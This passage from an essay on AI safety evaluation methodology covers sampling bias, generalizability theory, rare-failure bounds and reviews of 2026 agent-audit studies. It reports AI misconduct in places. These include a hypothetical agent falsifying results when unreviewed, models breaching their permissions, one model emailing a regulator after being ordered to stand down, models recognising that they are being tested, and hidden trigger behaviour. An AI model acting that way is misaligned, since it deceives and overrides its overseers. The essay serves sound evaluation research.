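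The choice of questions alone could produce this result. Suppose the traveller who used take-the-best knows only which American cities have a busy airport. When just one of two cities has such an airport, that city is larger in 60% of cases. She knows this, so she is 60% confident in each answer. If an experimenter draws 100 such pairs at random and she gets 60 right, she looks well calibrated. But if the experimenter makes the test harder by keeping all 40 misleading pairs and only 20 of the others, the traveller gets 20 out of 60 right. She is still 60% confident, so she now looks overconfident by 27 percentage points, although her reasoning hasn't changed.

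In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) tested this idea on 80 students in Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They also judged which city was larger in 300 pairs from a random sample of 25 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
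| General-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

In a second experiment, 97 other students were overconfident by 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions and by 2 to 4 points on the random pairs. Warning people about overconfidence and offering a prize for good performance had not reduced it.

The two sets of questions differed in difficulty as well as in how the researchers chose them. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore picked 50 pairs of cities that were as hard for the students as the general-knowledge questions, and overconfidence returned. They concluded that the overconfidence came from how the questions were selected, not from their topic. But the result also fits the view that hard questions make people overconfident however they are chosen. Peter Juslin, who had independently predicted the effect of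 sampling, replicated the effect in 1994. In 2000, he and two colleagues reviewed 130 datasets and found that overconfidence was close to zero on average when the questions were representative, even after they controlled for difficulty.

Much of the apparent overconfidence came from the list of questions, but critics have shown that this isn't the whole explanation. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that selecting questions at random did not always eliminate overconfidence. Others pointed out that people make random errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number, and these errors can look like overconfidence even if the feeling is accurate. An average bias of zero can also hide mistakes in both directions. In the first Konstanz experiment, students were right about random pairs only 91% of the time when they said they were certain, but they were too cautious when they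 were unsure, so some of the bias was in the people.

Evaluators of AI systems also collect hard cases, as OpenAI did for its adversarial suite. Selecting hard cases raises the measured failure rate and can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If an evaluator builds a suite from the old model's failures, the old model fails on all of it and the new one on about 10%. The new model then looks ten times safer, although users would see the same failure rate from both.

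### More runs or more environments

Once evaluators have a population of environments to sample from, they have to decide how many to use. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational tests, provides a way to calculate this. It divides the variation in scores by source. When several models run in the same environments, three sources affect how they compare:

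- Models: some models score higher than others on average over all environments.
- Interaction: a particular environment suits some models better than others.
- Noise: the same model scores differently when it repeats the same task.

If the evaluator uses E environments and runs each model R times in each, the generalizability coefficient is

V(models) / (V(models) + V(interaction)/E + V(noise)/(E × R))

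where V stands for variance. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' average scores in this evaluation and in another one with freshly sampled environments. A value near 1 means that a second evaluator would rank the models in nearly the same way.

Suppose the variances are 4 for models, 8 for the interaction and 4 for noise, and the evaluator can afford 100 runs per model.

| Environments | Runs in each | Calculation | Coefficient |
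|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 / (4 + 8 + 0.04) | 0.33 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 / (4 + 1.6 + 0.04) | 0.71 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.04) | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 0.08 + 0.04) | 0.97 |

The 100 runs reduce the noise equally in every row, but only adding environments reduces the interaction. An evaluator with one environment could run each model a million times and the coefficient would still be 0.33. The scores would look very precise, though, because each model would get almost the same average whenever anyone repeated the test. With one run per environment, the calculation is the same one that supported Epstein's reply to Mischel.

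These variances are invented, but a large interaction is realistic for agents, since the Codex harness had opposite effects on two models' closed-mindedness. To separate interaction from noise, an evaluator has to run at least some of the models more than once in the same environment. Otherwise, a model's unusually good result there might only be luck.

The coefficient applies to comparisons between models. If the evaluator wants to know whether one model is honest enough, it also matters that some environments are harder for every model, so the denominator also includes the variance between environments divided by E. If that variance is 10, the coefficient falls from 0.90 to 0.81 with 20 environments, and from 0.33 to 0.18 with one. An evaluation can therefore have enough environments to rank models but too few to establish how honest any one of them is.

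Even a high coefficient is a poor guide to which model is better in a single product. Suppose one model scores 2 points higher than another on average across all environments. With an interaction variance of 8, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4 across environments. If these differences follow a bell curve, the model with the higher average scores lower in about 31% of environments. A customer with one product should test both models in that product, because tests in other environments, however many, can't establish which is better there.

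The formula also assumes that the environments are a random sample from the population. Twenty versions of one coding task with different file names are closer to one environment than to twenty, and a sample of 20 coding tasks doesn't support conclusions about customer service.

### Rare and severe failures

A random sample of ordinary use contains very few dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of uses are risky and the system fails in 5% of these, while it fails in 0.01% of the rest. The formula for the deployment rate gives

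0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%.

A random sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 risky ones and yield about six failures, five of them in the risky cases. An evaluator could hardly tell from five failures whether the failure rate in risky cases is 2% or 9%.

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. If the evaluator takes 5,000 risky cases and 5,000 ordinary ones, the sample yields about 250 failures, nearly all of them risky cases. The standard error of the failure rate in risky cases drops from 2.2 percentage points to 0.3. But 250 failures in 10,000 cases is a rate of 2.5%, about 40 times the true rate in use. To estimate the true rate, the evaluator has to average the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of use.

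The best split between risky and ordinary cases depends on the purpose. The standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.024 percentage points with a simple random sample, 0.014 with an equal split, and 0.012 with about 1,800 risky cases and 8,200 ordinary ones. Ordinary cases seldom fail, but they are so common that uncertainty about their failure rate affects the overall estimate. All these estimates depend on knowing each group's share of uses. If 2% of uses are risky and the evaluator assumes 1%, the estimate will be about half the true rate, however many cases the evaluator tests.

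The 5,000 ordinary cases will probably include no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 5,000 ordinary cases, the bound is 0.06%, equal to the true rate for all uses together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that handles all 520 safely could still fail up to 0.57% of the time, or about once in 174 requests.

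The bound depends on several assumptions. The grader has to catch every failure, and if it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests must also be independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of prompts that are variations on one template, so a model that handles one will probably handle the others. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts then count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%. Above all, the cases have to come from the population the bound is meant to cover, so finding no failures on chemistry prompts gives no bound on how often an agent falsifies its reports.

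Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator is deciding between two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is about 0.07, so the odds fall about 14-fold. For p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about 23%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts at a failure rate of 1%, but 46,049 at a rate of 0.01%. For failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests with no failures would cut the odds by less than half. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that developers need other kinds of evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

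That conclusion is sound as long as the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Kaur's more striking claim, that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one, needs careful reading. At a failure rate of 1%, the evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure, as Kaur notes, favours the lower rate, just as no failures would. The claim doesn't mean that a test with no failures can outweigh proof that a model is capable of something catastrophic.

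### Representative, stress and factorial tests

An evaluator can still use a stratified sample to describe ordinary use by reweighting the results. Many evaluations have other purposes, and a design that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

| Design | How the evaluator chooses situations | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | At random from expected use | How often the system fails in use | Whether it has very rare failures |
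| Stress | For their danger or difficulty | That the system can fail, and how | How often it fails in use |
| Factorial | By combining chosen features in every way | Which features make it fail | How often each combination occurs |

A factorial test tries every combination of the features being studied, as the four settings did that separated an agent's regard for honesty from its regard for approval. Brunswik objected that such tests break up features that go together in life and sometimes produce combinations that never occur. As a result, the failure rate in a factorial test can be very different from the rate in use. Suppose a coding agent falsifies its results in 20% of jobs where the test files are open and nobody will review its work, and never otherwise. A factorial test tries all four combinations equally often and finds an average rate of 5%. In use, a fifth of jobs have open files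 and a fifth have no reviewer. If these features were unrelated, they would coincide in 4% of jobs and the rate would be 0.8%. But companies that leave files open may take more care to review the work, so that the two coincide in only 1% of jobs and the rate is 0.2%. The factorial test identifies the dangerous combination, but the evaluator needs information about real products to find out how often it occurs.

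Researchers can also mix the designs. In a 1937 study of how people judge faces, Brunswik and a colleague combined facial features systematically and left out the faces that looked unrealistic. None of the 33 factorial studies in Brunswik's tradition that Dhami and colleagues examined took even this step.

A stress test is more informative the better it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A second team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, so its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The two teams would look equally good if developers reported only how often attacks succeed against unsafe models. A long attack in which each attempt builds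 on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

### What evaluators did in 2026

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Brunswik's demand to AI agents. Qi, Li and colleagues argue that evaluators have focused on what to measure and neglected the distribution of situations in which to measure it. They propose dividing situations by features such as the type of task, the tools and the consequences of failure. The evaluator would then estimate how common and how dangerous each kind of situation is. The chosen set should cover both common and dangerous kinds, include situations with several pressures at once and avoid near-duplicates.

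Qi and colleagues tested 13 systems on 100 scenarios with simulated tools. The systems did nearly all the ordinary work correctly, but ten of them respected their permissions in fewer than half of the 22 scenarios about safety, such as a request to send confidential data to someone who claims to be an auditor. The researchers then added two protections to the harness. One marked all tool output as untrusted data, and the other blocked risky actions until someone confirmed them. Although the protections were based on a different model's failures, they reduced failures in all 13 systems. The failure score, which weights each failure by its severity, fell from 0.481 to zero for the larger of two OpenAI models but only from 0.462 to 0.443 for Qwen3 32B.

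The experiment shows that changing the harness can help many models while barely affecting one, but its scenarios aren't a representative sample of real use. The researchers invented them, deliberately made many of them adversarial and weighted them by severity alone, without estimating how often each kind occurs. The scores therefore can't predict failures in use. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, failed 19 of the 22 safety scenarios. If only 1% of its jobs were like those scenarios and it did the rest correctly, it would fail in less than 1% of jobs. Qi and colleagues recognise that the next step is to connect the scenarios to records of real use.

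In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to make invented situations convincing. They started from Petri, the tool in which one model plays the users and software around another. In the first method, the auditing model drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the version that looks most like real use goes into the audit. In the second, the tested model runs inside a real harness such as Claude Code. To measure realism, they showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the audit half the time.

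The first method raised the share of audits that passed as the more realistic from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. On coding tasks, the real harness raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet, and by at most 3 points for the other models. Combining the methods worked best on these tasks. All the models could still usually recognise the audit. Even when an audit began with the first message of a real coding session, neither method alone brought the share to 20% for Sonnet or Opus 4.8.

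Some of the measured gain may be an artifact of the measurement, because copies of the same model both chose the most convincing steps and judged the result. This matters less if the aim is only to keep that model from suspecting a test, since only its own impression is relevant then. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked these judgements against human ones.

Realism also changed which misconduct appeared. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found documented wrongdoing, a superior had bluntly ordered it to stand down and there was no human it could turn to. The more realistic audits never contained that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through ordinary channels instead. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused openly harmful requests in the original audits but went along with harm in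 the more realistic ones, where it was hidden in routine work or built up gradually. On the overall measure of concerning behaviour, GPT-5.5 did better in the more realistic audits and the other three models did worse.

These results don't settle which kind of audit was better, because the two kinds tested different situations. Making every scenario more ordinary may remove the rare circumstances the test was meant to cover. The more realistic audits drifted from their instructions, most of all for GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent the extra computing power on longer audits instead, they found more misconduct, but in less realistic conversations. A convincing scenario can still be very rare, so evaluators also need to know how common each situation is.

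### Situations that no sample includes

Representative design needs a population to sample from. A new product has no past users, so its developer can ask people who know the work. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, did this with social workers who observe school classrooms and use chatbots to think about what they have seen. The workers described who would use the system, what a good answer would involve, and how requests might differ. A language model then wrote test prompts from the description. Six of the workers reviewed these prompts and consistently found them more realistic than prompts from a model that had received only a short summary and some examples.

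Experts can describe the uses they foresee, but users often find others. Truong and colleagues measure the realism of a prompt's content by its similarity to examples from the experts, so a realistic but unforeseen request would get a low score. To get some idea of how much this matters, evaluators could take existing products, set aside the most recent kind of use, forecast its failure rate from the older kinds and measure the error. If such forecasts are usually off by a factor of five, a forecast for next year's uses should have a margin at least that wide.

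A deployed system also changes its own environment. People who find an agent reliable may stop checking its work and give it more dangerous jobs, and attackers look for whatever makes it fail. A sample that was representative before the release can therefore be out of date a month later. This is a good reason to report results separately for each kind of situation. If the share of risky uses rises from 1% to 3%, an evaluator can use the separate figures to calculate the new overall rate, about 0.16%, without further tests. An evaluator who published only the original 0.06% would have to repeat the tests. The separate figures also go out of date if the system starts to fail more often in one kind of situation, for instance because attackers have improved their methods, so developers need to keep sampling after the release.

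Narrow triggers are harder to handle because sampling is unlikely to find them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads that the year is 1984, which happens in one request out of ten million. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of including one of these. Stratifying helps only if somebody already suspects that the date matters. The trigger's rarity also doesn't protect against an attacker who knows it, since the attacker can include it in every request.

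Evidence about narrow triggers has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data or the model's internal activity. Developers can also limit what the system can do if a trigger exists, by locking files or requiring a person to confirm dangerous actions. None of these measures proves that there is no trigger. No method of choosing test cases can prove it either, which is a reason to add other evidence while still choosing the cases carefully.

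### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can judge how far a result applies only if they know how the evaluator got it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. Even exact numbers can be misleading. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from these figures what share of responses was harmful, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

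A useful report would state at least five things:

- Target population: the users, tasks and period to which the conclusion applies, such as "coding jobs by business customers in the next three months". A stress test should state that it does not estimate a rate of failure in use.
- Sampling frame: the list or source from which the evaluator drew the cases, such as last month's conversations or scenarios that experts wrote. The report should explain how the evaluator chose among them, which groups were oversampled and by how much, and how many cases were variations on one another.
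- Harness: the system prompt, tools, memory, permissions and safeguards, with their versions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, add that the report should make clear what it compares. If every model ran in the same harness, a difference in scores supports a claim about the models in that harness. If each developer supplied its own harness, it supports a claim only about the complete systems.
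- Variation across settings: the number of failures and tests in each kind of situation, how much the results differed between environments and between repeated runs, and any environments in which the ranking of the models reversed. A group with no failures needs an upper bound in place of a zero.
- Gaps: the uses that the frame left out, the share of real use they may represent, how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and the failures too rare for a sample of this size to detect.
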